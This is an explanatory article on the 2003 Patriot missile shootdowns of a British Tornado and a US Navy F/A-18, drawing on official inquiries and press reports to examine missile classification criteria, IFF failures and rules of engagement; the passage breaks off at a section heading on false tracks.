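# Missing anomaly signals in the 2003 Patriot shootdowns of a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18

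## The Patriot system and the two shootdowns in outline

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two aircraft from their own coalition. On 22 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado GR4A as it descended towards its base at Ali Al Salem in Kuwait, killing the pilot and the navigator. The soldiers who fired had mistaken it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar emissions. On 2 April, Patriot fire brought down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala, in central Iraq, as it returned to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two Patriot batteries and their command center had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

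The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the details of the first loss and puts it at 23:48 on 22 March. It was already 2:48 a.m. on 23 March in Kuwait, so accounts may use either date. The main official account of the second loss is a summary by US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war. The summary reached the public through press reports such as The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

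### The battery, its crew and the command center

The Army organizes Patriot in battalions, but the unit that fires is the battery, which official reports also call a fire unit. According to the U.S. Army's field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a battery has one radar, one control station, a power plant, a set of antenna masts and up to eight launchers. The radar steers its beam electronically across the sector it faces, and the crew has to turn the whole radar shelter to look elsewhere. The radar searches the sky, tracks what it finds, sends the coded queries used to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and guides the outgoing missile.

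Patriot batteries in Iraq fired two kinds of interceptor. The older PAC-2 is guided from the ground and explodes near its target, while the newer PAC-3 carries its own seeker and destroys the target by hitting it. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a later manual chapter, lists a launcher's capacity as four PAC-2s or sixteen PAC-3s.

During an air battle, the control station, a shelter on the back of a truck, is the only part of the battery with people in it. An officer and an enlisted soldier sit at two screens, and a third soldier works the communications. In *Blue On Blue*, the television reporter Riggs (2004) described one such pair in a battalion he accompanied in Kuwait before the invasion. The tactical control officer sat on the right. The tactical control assistant, on the left, used a joystick to "hook" a target on the screen and start finding out whose it was. Against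 a real missile, they would have had a few minutes at best, and perhaps only seconds.

The battalion command center, officially the Information and Coordination Central (ICC), controls up to six batteries. Inside, it looks much like a control station, with consoles for a tactical director and an assistant and a panel between them that displays the status of every battery. But it lacks the equipment that connects a control station to a radar and launchers. Its crew therefore relies on data from the batteries' radars or from outside data links, so when the ICC agrees with a battery, it may be relying on that battery's own data.

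The command center can also exchange data with the brigade, neighboring battalions and the Air Force's control network. The batteries' own data equipment handles only Patriot's internal data language, so the command center is their only source of data-link information about the wider airspace. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance in the war and wrote that a battery "can be very much alone" on the battlefield. It added that in some cases even the connection to the battalion was weak.

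### From radar return to launch

A computer in the control station builds tracks from radar returns. A track is a running estimate of one object's position and motion. Sometimes the computer builds a false track, which is a track for an object that is not there, and it can look just like a real one on the screen.

Two separate questions then arise about each track. The first is what kind of object it is. The computer determines this by classification, comparing the track's flight profile and other traits with limits that programmers have set in advance, called the classification criteria. Possible results include an anti-radiation missile and a tactical ballistic missile. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) defines a tactical ballistic missile as one whose rocket burns only in the first part of the flight, after which the missile follows a ballistic arc. The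 Scud, which Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, is a familiar example.

The system and its crew must also determine whose object it is. The 1987 manual lists six categories, of which four are variants of "friend" and the others are "unknown" and "hostile". The crew can let the computer assign the category or do it by hand. Much of the evidence for this identification comes from IFF (identification friend or foe), in which a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically answers a coded radio signal. Coalition forces in Iraq used two IFF modes, the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4.

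These questions are nominally independent, and they remain so for an aircraft, which may belong to anyone. For a missile, the answer to each affects the other. A crew that believes a missile is coming straight at it has little reason to keep asking who owns the missile. The IFF result also affects the classification because, as the Ministry of Defence explained, the lack of a reply is one of the traits Patriot uses to recognize a hostile missile.

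The crew sees the computer's conclusion as a symbol, without the evidence behind it. According to Riggs, an operator who wanted to know whether a "missile" was moving at a missile's speed had to press a tab and read the track data.

The rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a weapon may be used and on whose authority, determine whether the crew may then fire. A switch determines whether the system waits for the crew. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until a human authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a human stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of operator vigilance after the shootdowns. He complains that automatic mode, which the designers had adapted from an older anti-missile system, is close to all-or-nothing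 because operators have few points at which they can influence what the computer does once it is on.

Crews can intervene at a few points. A launcher can be on standby or ready, and a launcher on standby will not fire even when the system is in automatic mode. In that mode, an order to make launchers ready therefore works as an order to shoot, which played a part in the loss of the F/A-18. A crew can also abort an interceptor in flight if it realizes the mistake in time.

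Hawley calls the computer's engagement logic "brittle", meaning that it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. A related idea is tested conditions, the situations for which engineers had designed and tested the system and instructors had trained its crews. A crew has some reason to believe the symbol under those conditions and less reason outside them, but it is hard to notice the change from inside a truck with two screens.

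An anomaly signal is any cue that casts doubt on a particular classification or shows that the system has left its tested conditions. Examples would be a track classified as a ballistic missile that flies at the speed of an aircraft, or a run of tracks for missiles that never land. A halt condition is a rule, set beforehand, that blocks any launch after a given signal appears until someone has made a further check. Semi-automatic mode, by contrast, requires a human decision before every launch, whether or not anything looks odd. The drawback of a halt condition is that a real missile keeps approaching while the crew checks.

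### Patriot's assignment in Iraq

*Patriot*, from the research institute CSIS, notes that the system began as an antiaircraft weapon and that only later versions could engage ballistic missiles. Under the 1997 manual, Patriot units still had to protect troops and important sites from every type of airborne threat. According to the Defense Science Board, however, Patriot's job in Iraq was to defend against tactical ballistic missiles, and it "had no assigned air defense role". It also had a self-defense role against anti-radiation missiles, which threaten the radar itself.

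The classification step therefore mattered more than the general description of the system suggests. Patriot's assignment did not include shooting at aircraft, even Iraqi ones. The Tornado and the F/A-18 became targets because the system had placed them in the two classes of object that Patriot was there to shoot. If it had classified them correctly, they very probably would not have been fired on, and nobody would have needed to establish whose aircraft they were.

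Accounts of who commanded the batteries differ somewhat. According to the Ministry of Defence, a US-led air operations center in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defense, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's ground-based air defense. Hawley gives a simpler account, in which the Air Force had operational control of Patriot units. Either way, the rules of engagement allowed a battery to fire in self-defense, as the one that shot down the Tornado did.

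The sources also differ on the size of the deployment, mainly in the number of allied units. The Defense Science Board gives up to 40 American fire units and 22 from four coalition nations. The U.S. Army press release *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* gives 41 active-duty Army batteries and 13 coalition ones, spread over eight countries. Both sources give about 41,000 coalition sorties in the same airspace.

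Patriot did well against its assigned targets. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas it was defending, and batteries engaged all nine. The Army announced nine kills. The Defense Science Board declared eight of the engagements successes, because other sensors had observed them well enough, and judged the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had, but the Board thought they were still somewhat demanding targets because of their short range and the wish to intercept possible chemical warheads at high altitude.

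Nine missiles and two friendly aircraft make eleven engagements by US units, of which 18 percent were mistakes. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calls that rate unacceptable. Set against 41,000 sorties, the same two losses come to about one in 20,000. Both figures are correct, but the first says more about a halt condition, which matters only when a launch is imminent. A perfect one would have stopped two of these eleven engagements without delaying the other nine long enough to let a missile through. (Neither figure covers the false tracks at which nobody fired.)

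In a third friendly-fire incident, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot believed to be an enemy missile site. No one was hurt. The pilot made the identification error, so the incident has little bearing on Patriot's own classifications.

### The inquiries and what they made public

Several bodies investigated the shootdowns, and most of their findings are still secret. The fullest public account of either shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's six-page summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry, from May 2004. The Board worked in parallel with the US Army's investigators and shared information with them. It had the Tornado's accident data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. It named eight contributory factors without ranking them. Five concern Patriot and how its crews used it; the others are the Tornado's IFF equipment, the routing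 of aircraft, and the instructions to aircrew.

US Central Command issued its findings on the Tornado in the same month, and they differed from the RAF Board's. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), officials said the aircraft was misidentified because its transponder had failed. The investigators found that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defense, had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, and had not been negligent. Both inquiries found that the crew obeyed its rules, but the RAF Board also criticized the rules themselves. That criticism is more useful for understanding what could have stopped the launch.

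Central Command's summary on the F/A-18 appeared in December 2004, more than 20 months after the shootdown. A spokeswoman told The Washington Post that the head of the command, General John Abizaid, had asked for a review of the findings, but she did not know the outcome. The summary describes how the batteries and the command center came to agree that the target was a missile, but it does not explain how they could mistake an aircraft's radar profile for that of a faster object. The spokeswoman also said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley, however, reports that an Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the battalion's tactical director for failing to call off the engagement. Higher command may have turned the recommendation down, but neither source settles this.

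The reports of the Army's boards of inquiry are classified, and the public knows them mainly through phrases Hawley quotes in his unclassified work. The Defense Science Board's full report is also classified, and its public summary, dated January 2005, has only about three pages of findings and recommendations. An appendix lists the briefings the board's task force heard, including ones on an Army Inspector General investigation, an Air Force friendly-fire investigation and work by the Center for Naval Analyses, but gives little beyond titles and the briefers' names.

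Even the people with full access lacked some of the data they needed. The Defense Science Board concluded that the friendly-fire incidents generally involved a complex chain of failures, and that the data were often insufficient to establish the exact causes. More data is probably missing for the F/A-18 than for the Tornado, whose own recorder survived. Riggs reported that none of the electronic data recorders in the Patriot battalion that shot down the F/A-18 had been working. Soldiers there had often complained to his team that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce.

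## How the Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile

The lost Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair flying home to Ali Al Salem with a larger group of coalition aircraft. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq*, the pilot was Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main and the navigator was Flight Lieutenant David Williams. They had just attacked targets in southwest Baghdad, according to BBC News' 2006 report on the inquest, *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'*.

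Back in Kuwaiti airspace, the two men went through their checks and noted that the IFF switches were in the right positions. Air traffic control had cleared them to land, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website. The pilot then started down, from 23,000 feet according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the shootdown, calls the maneuver a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the airfield, then dives towards the runway. The Ministry of Defence mentions only a descent that kept to the published speeds and heights.

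The crew in the battery's control station was watching for ballistic missiles. As ZG710 began to descend, the computer classified its track as an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol for the track showed it heading directly at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, but the Tornado didn't reply because its transponder had failed without any warning to the airmen. The crew then fired one interceptor, a PAC-2 according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), and it hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet before either man had begun to eject.

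An account of the Tornado shootdown needs to explain how the Patriot system came to assign a missile's symbol to a bomber that was on its way to land, and why nothing in the next minute counted against that classification.

### Why a descending jet met the criteria

The RAF Board of Inquiry found that ZG710 met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile as it started its descent. Programmers had based those criteria on the many such missiles available around the world, which made the criteria "very broad", in the Ministry of Defence's words. McCarthy suggests they were broad because the Army places Patriot units all over the world and the system has to recognize missiles that fly in very different ways.

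The real limits are secret, but invented numbers can show the problem. Suppose one missile approaches at 450 mph on a shallow path and another dives steeply at 2,000 mph. If the computer checks speed and descent angle separately, then to recognize both missiles it must accept every speed from 450 to 2,000 mph and every angle from the shallow path to the steep dive. It will then accept any combination of those speeds and angles, including many that no missile flies.

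| Trait (all figures illustrative) | Limits covering many missiles | Limits fitted to one fast missile | Jet flying level | Jet descending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 400–2,200 mph | 1,200–2,200 mph | 500 mph | 500 mph |
| Altitude | up to 60,000 ft | up to 40,000 ft | 23,000 ft | 20,000 ft |
| Descent angle | 5–60° | 15–60° | 0° | 7° |
| IFF reply | none | none | none | none |
| Classified as a missile? | | | no, under either set | yes, under the broad set only |

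In this example, a jet with a dead transponder meets three of the four broad limits in level flight, and it meets the fourth, descent angle, when the pilot dives. The narrower limits exclude the diving jet on both speed and angle, but this is because the example assumes a fast missile. Tightening the limits would help less if the expected weapon were slow.

Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that Patriot should have been able to tell relatively slow aircraft from fast Iraqi rockets. That is a fair expectation for ballistic missiles, but speed can distinguish an aircraft from an anti-radiation missile only if the programmed limits exclude aircraft speeds. Limits based on missiles worldwide may not have done so.

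The Board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter, based on the known threat from Iraq". According to McCarthy, this would not have required new software. The battalion command center could normally have sent details of the local threat over its data link. Even without the link, it could have passed instructions by voice, and the crew could have typed narrower limits into the control station. McCarthy cites no source for these details. If they are right, the Army could have corrected the criteria before the shootdown with equipment already in Kuwait.

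If the limits are so tight that they describe only the expected missiles, a battery may fail to recognize an unexpected one. McCarthy accounts for this risk by advising that the limits be neither too broad nor too narrow. How much the risk mattered in 2003 depends on which missiles Iraq had.

Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems during the war, according to The Times. Aircraft normally carry such missiles, and *What Happened to the Iraqi Air Force?* (Haulman, 2015) found that the Iraqi Air Force did not fly a single sortie against the invasion. Haulman, a historian at the US Air Force's research agency, reproduces a 2002 inventory that lists 85 Iraqi jets of types with an attack role, including 20 Mirage F-1s and 20 Su-22s, so Iraq had aircraft that might have carried an anti-radiation missile. But the inventory does not cover weapons, and the Board did not describe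 the "known threat" it had in mind, so it remains unclear whether Iraq had any usable anti-radiation missiles.

It would be unfair to judge the crew by the record of the whole war, because the shootdown came in its first days, when, according to The Cove's article, nobody knew whether Iraq could still fly manned aircraft. But it was possible to tell whether an Iraqi aircraft was in the sky that night that could have launched this missile. In Coyle's view, "any aircraft up there was either ours or British". A missile with no aircraft to launch it should have looked odd to anyone who could see the wider airspace, but this crew could not see it.

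### The self-defense rules

The self-defense rules let a battery fire without waiting for permission when a missile was closing on its radar. Their exact text is not public. According to The Cove's article, the battery's standing order was "weapons tight", which allows a crew to engage targets it has identified as hostile.

For a suspected anti-radiation missile, the computer's classification supplied most of the identification. The rest came from the IFF query, which a real missile never answers. The crew would have expected silence if the classification was correct, so the query could have saved the Tornado only if the aircraft had replied.

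The Board concluded that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a friendly aircraft from being classified as a missile and engaged. Caplin (2004), the junior defense minister who announced the findings to Parliament, was more specific, saying that the rules did not protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had stopped working. Rules of engagement cannot prevent a computer from misclassifying an aircraft; they can only prevent a crew from acting on the result. Coyle, outside the Board, had reached a similar view. He told the Los Angeles Times that if Patriot could not distinguish a missile from an airplane, its crews needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement".

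### What a longer look at the flight path would have shown

According to the Ministry of Defence, the Board found that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed. This cue did not depend on radio, codes or help from another unit.

A jet descending towards an airfield and a missile diving at a radar in roughly the same direction can briefly produce very similar radar returns. The returns later diverge because the pilot has to slow down, level off and line up with a runway, while the missile has to keep heading for the radar. A classification made at the start of the descent is therefore based on the part of the flight in which the two are hardest to tell apart. It may be the best classification available from those few seconds of data and still be a poor basis for firing.

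The classification was provisional, although the crew may have had little reason to see it that way. The symbol did not show how many seconds of flight the classification was based on. Instructors had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so it was unlikely to wait for more data.

It is less certain how long the crew could have waited. The Board put the crew's time to decide whether to engage at about one minute. The Cove's article also allows about one minute for the decision, but it puts three minutes between the classification and the destruction of the aircraft and gives no source for that figure. The two figures may measure different spans, since the three minutes could include the first IFF query, a repeated query that the article mentions, the decision and the interceptor's flight.

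The Tornado lost about 5,000 feet between the reported heights of 23,000 feet and 17,938 feet. If that took one minute, the descent was steep, which agrees with McCarthy's combat landing and The Times' statement that the pilot lost height rapidly. Over three minutes, the rate would have been only about 1,700 feet a minute, much like an airliner's. Three minutes therefore looks too long if the computer classified the track only after the descent began. This is not conclusive, since the starting height comes from a newspaper and the pilot may have begun the descent gently.

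The Times is less reliable on distance. It puts the aircraft about 16 miles from the battery when the missile hit, and calls this one minute's flying time. That would mean a speed of 960 mph, which is well above the speed of sound and unlikely for a jet coming in to land. At 500 mph, the distance would take nearly two minutes. BBC News also gives a figure of 16 miles, but as the distance to the airbase.

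The crew could have noticed much more in three minutes than in one. An object at twice the speed of sound covers about 70 miles in three minutes, so if the longer figure is right, the supposed missile was taking a long time to arrive, which was itself an anomaly signal.

The Board's public summary does not estimate how soon Patriot would have reclassified the Tornado. It might have taken ten more seconds, well within the time the crew had, or it might have happened only after a real missile would have struck. The Board also qualified its finding with "probably", and no public account reports that anyone replayed the recorded flight through Patriot's software to check.

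### An isolated battery near a return route

The battery's main task that night was to protect ground troops from missile attack. It was operating autonomously because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The Ministry of Defence describes a makeshift arrangement in which the crew could radio a neighboring battery that had voice and data links to the battalion command center. According to McCarthy, the command center was close to the battery, at Camp Doha, but he judges that relaying messages took too long for the crew to check a suspected missile with the command center before the missile arrived.

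The missing link also left the battery without one set of IFF codes and without identifications from other radars, such as those on AWACS surveillance aircraft. According to McCarthy, commanders deliberately used the battery in this condition, accepting a reduced view of the airspace to protect the troops at Camp Doha. He could not establish whether they had considered the danger to friendly aircraft, but suggests they may have expected the encrypted IFF to be enough.

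The Board thought that with a fuller picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognize ZG710 as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. The Cove's article agrees and lists some of what the crew would have seen. ZG710 was one of a pair, the other Tornado had a working IFF, and the flight was following the published airspace procedures, none of which would be expected of an Iraqi missile.

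The battery's own radar may have picked up some of that evidence. If it was tracking the other Tornado, the crew's screens showed a friendly aircraft, answering identification queries, not far from a "missile" heading for the same airfield. None of the published accounts establishes whether the crew saw the other Tornado or gives the distance between the two aircraft, so it is hard to tell how obvious it would have been that they were a pair.

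The return route brought the Tornado and the Patriot battery together. ZG710 followed the published procedures for speed and height, but the planners who wrote them had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the likely arcs of their missiles. The Board said that the Tornado might otherwise have taken a different route. The planning broke down even though liaison staff in the land and air headquarters and at the local US Air Force control center were available to pass on this kind of information.

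Sources disagree about where the battery stood. McCarthy places it near Camp Doha, the Los Angeles Times says it was protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait, and The Times puts it on the border with Iraq. The location matters because the symbol showed an object coming directly towards the crew. If the battery lay roughly in line with the approach to Ali Al Salem, every aircraft landing from that direction would have seemed to be heading for it, so the direction of flight would have been poor evidence of an attack.

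BBC News reported that Andrew Walker, the coroner at the 2006 inquest, called the deaths "entirely avoidable" and criticized the siting of an autonomous battery so close, in his view, to a busy flight path. In the Irish Examiner's *British airman's death 'entirely avoidable'*, he blamed "glaring failures" for the classification itself. The Board criticized the route instead. Either the battery or the route could have been moved, but the route would presumably have been easier to change because the battery had troops to protect.

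The Defense Science Board later called for safe return corridors, which are agreed routes for friendly aircraft coming back from a mission. A corridor can keep aircraft away from batteries. Where it has to pass near one, the battery's crew can also use it to check a classification, because a supposed missile that stays inside the corridor at the published height and speed is probably an aircraft. But the crew has to know where the corridor is. According to The Cove's article, Patriot crews rely on digital links to overlay such airspace measures on the radar picture, and this battery had no such links. A corridor might therefore have done little to protect ZG710 unless it had kept the aircraft out of the battery's range or someone had given the crew its boundaries before the night's flying.

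### The false-track explanation

In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, MIT physicist Postol proposed a different cause for the friendly-fire incidents. He suspected that interference between Patriot radars had created false tracks that looked like ballistic missiles. In 2005, a year after the RAF Board's findings came out, MIT Technology Review repeated his theory as a possible partial explanation for both shootdowns.

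The theory fits the Tornado poorly. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, while Postol's slides show the paths of ballistic missiles. A false track is also not needed to explain the classification, since the Board found that ZG710's real flight profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Interference was physically possible because another Patriot battery was nearby, but no published evidence suggests that it occurred in this engagement.

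Postol also told MIT Technology Review that two of the interceptors had made large course corrections to reach the friendly jets, as they might have if the crews had fired at false targets. The magazine does not specify which interceptors he meant. Two PAC-3s hit the F/A-18, so he may have meant those. By the Board's account, the battery fired at the Tornado's own track, so the PAC-2 would not have had to turn away from a false target to hit the Tornado.

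## Why identification signals did not mark the aircraft as friendly

According to the Ministry of Defence, the RAF Board concluded that a Mode 4 reply to the battery's IFF query would have prevented Patriot from classifying the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and engaging it. A reply could therefore override Patriot's other evidence, but only if the equipment on both the aircraft and the battery worked. Investigators traced the Tornado's IFF failure in some detail, but it is not publicly known whether anyone sent the F/A-18 a query.

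### How an IFF exchange works

An interrogator, on the ground or in another aircraft, transmits a coded radio signal, and a transponder in the aircraft being identified replies with a code. If the reply matches a valid code held by the interrogator, the system can mark the track as a friend. The system has five modes, which can work alone or in parallel. In the unencrypted Mode 1, the battery has to know which codes are currently valid. In the encrypted Mode 4, which dates from the 1960s according to the U.S. Air Force's *AWACS tests new identification system*, the interrogator and transponder also need matching secret keys.

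A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy should not be able to produce one. But an enemy has no reason to reply, so there is no corresponding signal that identifies an enemy. The newer Mode 5 has the same limit. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes it as a way to identify friendly platforms that carry a transponder, and expects other techniques to help identify enemies and neutrals.

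A friendly aircraft whose transponder is broken or switched off does not reply to a query, just like an enemy aircraft or missile. A wrong or missing code in either the aircraft or the Patriot battery also prevents a valid exchange, and interference can spoil a reply. In older systems, every transponder in range answers every query, so replies overlap in busy airspace. European Security & Defence's *Identification Friend or Foe* (2022) describes how engineers solved this for air traffic control by sending each query to a single aircraft's address, "much like a telephone number". They finished designing that scheme in 1975, when Mode 4 already existed.

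Too many queries can also overwhelm the transponder. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported on a briefing in which the Army's lessons-learned center said this had happened in earlier tests and exercises. Whatever the cause, the battery receives no valid reply and cannot tell why from that alone.

### Silence as evidence of a missile

Patriot reasonably treated a missing reply as one trait of a hostile missile, since a missile never gives a valid reply. The weight given to a missing reply should depend on how often friendly aircraft also fail to reply and on how rare missiles are.

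The share of friendly aircraft that failed to answer and the share of tracks that were missiles are not public for that night, but invented figures can show how much silence changes the probability that a track is a missile. Suppose one friendly aircraft in 20 fails to answer. Missiles never answer, so silence is 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If the crew initially considers the two equally likely, silence raises the probability of a missile to about 95 percent. If only one such track in 100 is a missile, silence raises the probability to about 17 percent, and the track is still probably friendly.

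The crew also risked counting the lack of a reply twice. A reply would have prevented the computer from classifying the aircraft as a missile, so the computer had presumably already taken the lack of one into account when it displayed the missile symbol. The crew's own query then also went unanswered. The repeated query in The Cove's article fits this sequence.

A second query is worth sending because it may succeed if interference disrupted the first, but a second silence does not rule out a dead transponder. In the example above, a crew that treated the second silence as independent evidence would raise its estimate from 17 percent to about 80 percent, even though it would have learned nothing new if the transponder was dead.

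Patriot crews did not usually fire on an aircraft just because it failed to answer an identification query. Mode 4 identification worked badly in Iraq, so crews had probably seen many friendly aircraft fail to answer, and they shot down two in the whole war. Their job did not include shooting at aircraft. The danger arose when an aircraft failed to answer and its flight profile also fitted a missile.

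### The Tornado's transponder

Ground crew tested ZG710's Mode 4 before the engines started, and it passed. They checked no other mode because the procedures did not require it. An RAF Regiment unit equipped with Rapier, a short-range air defense missile, regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, and it did not report ZG710 or log a fault. The lack of a report is weaker evidence than the ground check, because the unit may not have queried the aircraft.

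The Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any IFF query during the mission, so the transponder may not have worked at any point on the flight to Baghdad and back. The Cove's article notes that the crew's checks did not include a positive challenge and response, in which someone queries the aircraft and confirms that it has answered. The navigator could verify that the switches were in the right positions, but not that the transponder was replying.

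The Board ruled out external damage to the IFF and concluded that the navigator had not switched it off, either accidentally or deliberately. Riggs reported that the first account to reach one Patriot battery blamed the dead crew, and that early news stories said they had failed to turn the IFF on.

The most likely explanation was a power supply failure. Investigators found that the cockpit might not display certain power failures affecting the IFF. A British defense official told The Times that a warning light should have come on, but that the power failure had disabled it. If so, the light depended on the same power supply it was meant to monitor.

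The RAF had a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the failure. The Board also found that the instructions on flying without IFF were misleading and listed them as a contributory factor. Those instructions seem unlikely to have affected this flight, since the crew believed their IFF was working.

Someone outside the aircraft might have noticed that ZG710's identification replies were missing, because it had crossed airspace full of coalition radars and air traffic control had cleared it to land. The Board's public summary does not record whether any controller did.

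### The codes missing from the battery

The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout the engagement. A fault was worth ruling out because, according to UPI (2003), Patriot crews had a history of accidentally kicking and damaging the IFF processor, which sits at the base of the radar panel. In a maintenance flyer, the Army told operators to keep their feet away from it.

However, nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 1, so the battery lacked an identification method that should have worked with all of them. The Board thought that the lack of voice and data links to the battalion might have made the codes harder to obtain. It concluded that the missing codes had increased the probability of the accident. McCarthy notes that the battery was left with only Mode 4 to identify aircraft, and that Mode 4 failed.

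The codes might not have saved ZG710. The Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had replied in any mode, and a power failure could have disabled both modes at once. Two modes back each other up well if they fail for different reasons. If each failed independently one time in 20, both would fail together only one time in 400. The missing codes were probably more dangerous to aircraft on which only Mode 4 had failed.

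Neither side had a clear signal that its part of the identification exchange was impaired. The airmen had set their switches correctly and had no warning light. The soldiers may have known that they lacked the Mode 1 codes, but no published account describes an on-screen reminder of this when a track did not respond. The Patriot crew also had up to 50 tracks to monitor at the time, according to FlightGlobal.

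The Cove's article describes the result as the lack of an IFF "circuit-breaker" to stop Patriot's automatic processes from classifying the Tornado as hostile. Such a safeguard would have been easier to build around the battery's missing Mode 1 codes than around a dead transponder. The crew could have found that the battery had no codes before any track appeared, but the battery could not distinguish an aircraft with a dead transponder from a missile by querying it.

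### Mode 4 in exercises and in Iraq

Mode 4 had problems beyond the Tornado's faulty transponder. The Defense Science Board found that it "performed very poorly" in the war. This was "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had shown the same thing, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. Its recommendation to "find and fix the Mode IV IFF problem(s)" suggests that the cause was still unclear when it finished its work in 2004, more than a year after the shootdowns.

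The Army's own briefing, as reported by Government Executive, said that electronic means of identifying aircraft had shown "low reliability" and that the share of aircraft positively identified in past exercises and tests in the region "remains too low". It attributed this to "too many points of failure". Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, told the magazine that joint tests in the early 1990s had already found communications problems in telling friend from foe.

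None of these sources gives a failure rate for Mode 4, though the Defense Science Board's classified report may contain one. The nearest published figures come from Green Flag, a 1988 exercise that simulated a battle with jammed radios and IFF. UPI, citing a master's thesis by retired Marine major Jeffrey Chlebowski, reports that Patriot batteries "fired on" friendly fighters 50 percent of the time when they strayed into zones reserved for missiles. With IFF restored, the rate fell to 6 percent.

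IFF thus prevented nearly nine in ten mistaken shots, which helps explain why commanders might have relied on it. But the remaining 6 percent is not a failure rate for Mode 4, because it also reflects crews' decisions and covers only aircraft that had strayed into a missile zone, and because UPI does not specify which IFF modes were in use.

Pilots and operators knew about the weakness well before the invasion, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents involving software. It attributes the lack of a fix to the Pentagon's process for buying Patriot's software, in which users gave feedback only when development was nearly complete and the basic design was hard to change. The study blames the poor IFF performance on technology from Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor. The Defense Science Board's public summary criticizes Mode 4, which has equipment both in the aircraft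 and on the ground, but does not say which equipment was at fault. A flawed process for buying software could explain why Patriot handled a missing reply badly, but not a transponder failure in the British jet.

After the loss of the F/A-18, commanders told pilots to use the more reliable unencrypted IFF, according to an article on the website Trench Art that draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war. This would have helped only where the batteries had the codes.

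### What is known about the F/A-18's IFF

No public finding establishes whether Nathan White's transponder was working. The Navy generally required a positive Mode 4 check before each carrier flight, according to UPI. But the Tornado had also passed a preflight check.

CNA (2018), an American research organization that analyzes military operations, reports that an E-3 early warning aircraft was tracking White's F/A-18 and the one flying with it. The E-3 crew reported both jets as friendly as they entered Patriot coverage. Patriot was also tracking them, but it classified them as unknown and did not match its tracks with the E-3's.

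CNA cites a 2005 study by its analyst Larry Lewis, who had briefed the Defense Science Board's task force, so CNA's account probably rests on more than press reports. The account does not explain how the E-3 crew had identified the two jets. If the crew had used IFF, the transponders were working and the fault was probably on Patriot's side. If they had relied on radio contact or the flight plan, their report is not evidence of whether the transponders worked.

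Patriot's failure to recognize either jet also suggests that a single broken transponder was not the cause. White's father, Dennis, made this argument to UPI three weeks after the shootdown. His son had been flying close to his squadron commander, whose aircraft would have had IFF too, so either that aircraft "wasn't identifying either or the Army failed to identify". In April 2003, before he developed his false-track theory, Postol told the Los Angeles Times that he also suspected the way Patriot interpreted IFF signals.

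Two separate transponder faults on one mission would be unlikely, but one cause could have affected both jets. For example, they belonged to the same squadron and could both have been carrying the wrong codes. Heavy interference could also have affected both.

It is unclear whether the batteries sent IFF queries to tracks that the computer had classified as ballistic missiles. In the Tornado's case, a crew did query a suspected anti-radiation missile, but a crew might see less point in querying an object that appeared to be following a ballistic arc. CNA and Riggs describe track data that the soldiers did not examine before the launch, but neither mentions an IFF query. The command center could not have sent a query itself because it had no radar.

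Even a correct reply to a query might not have marked the track as friendly. The system matches each reply to a track by position. If the missile symbol was a false track some distance from the real aircraft, White's transponder could have replied correctly without the system linking that reply to the false track.

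## False missile tracks on Patriot radars and what was known of them

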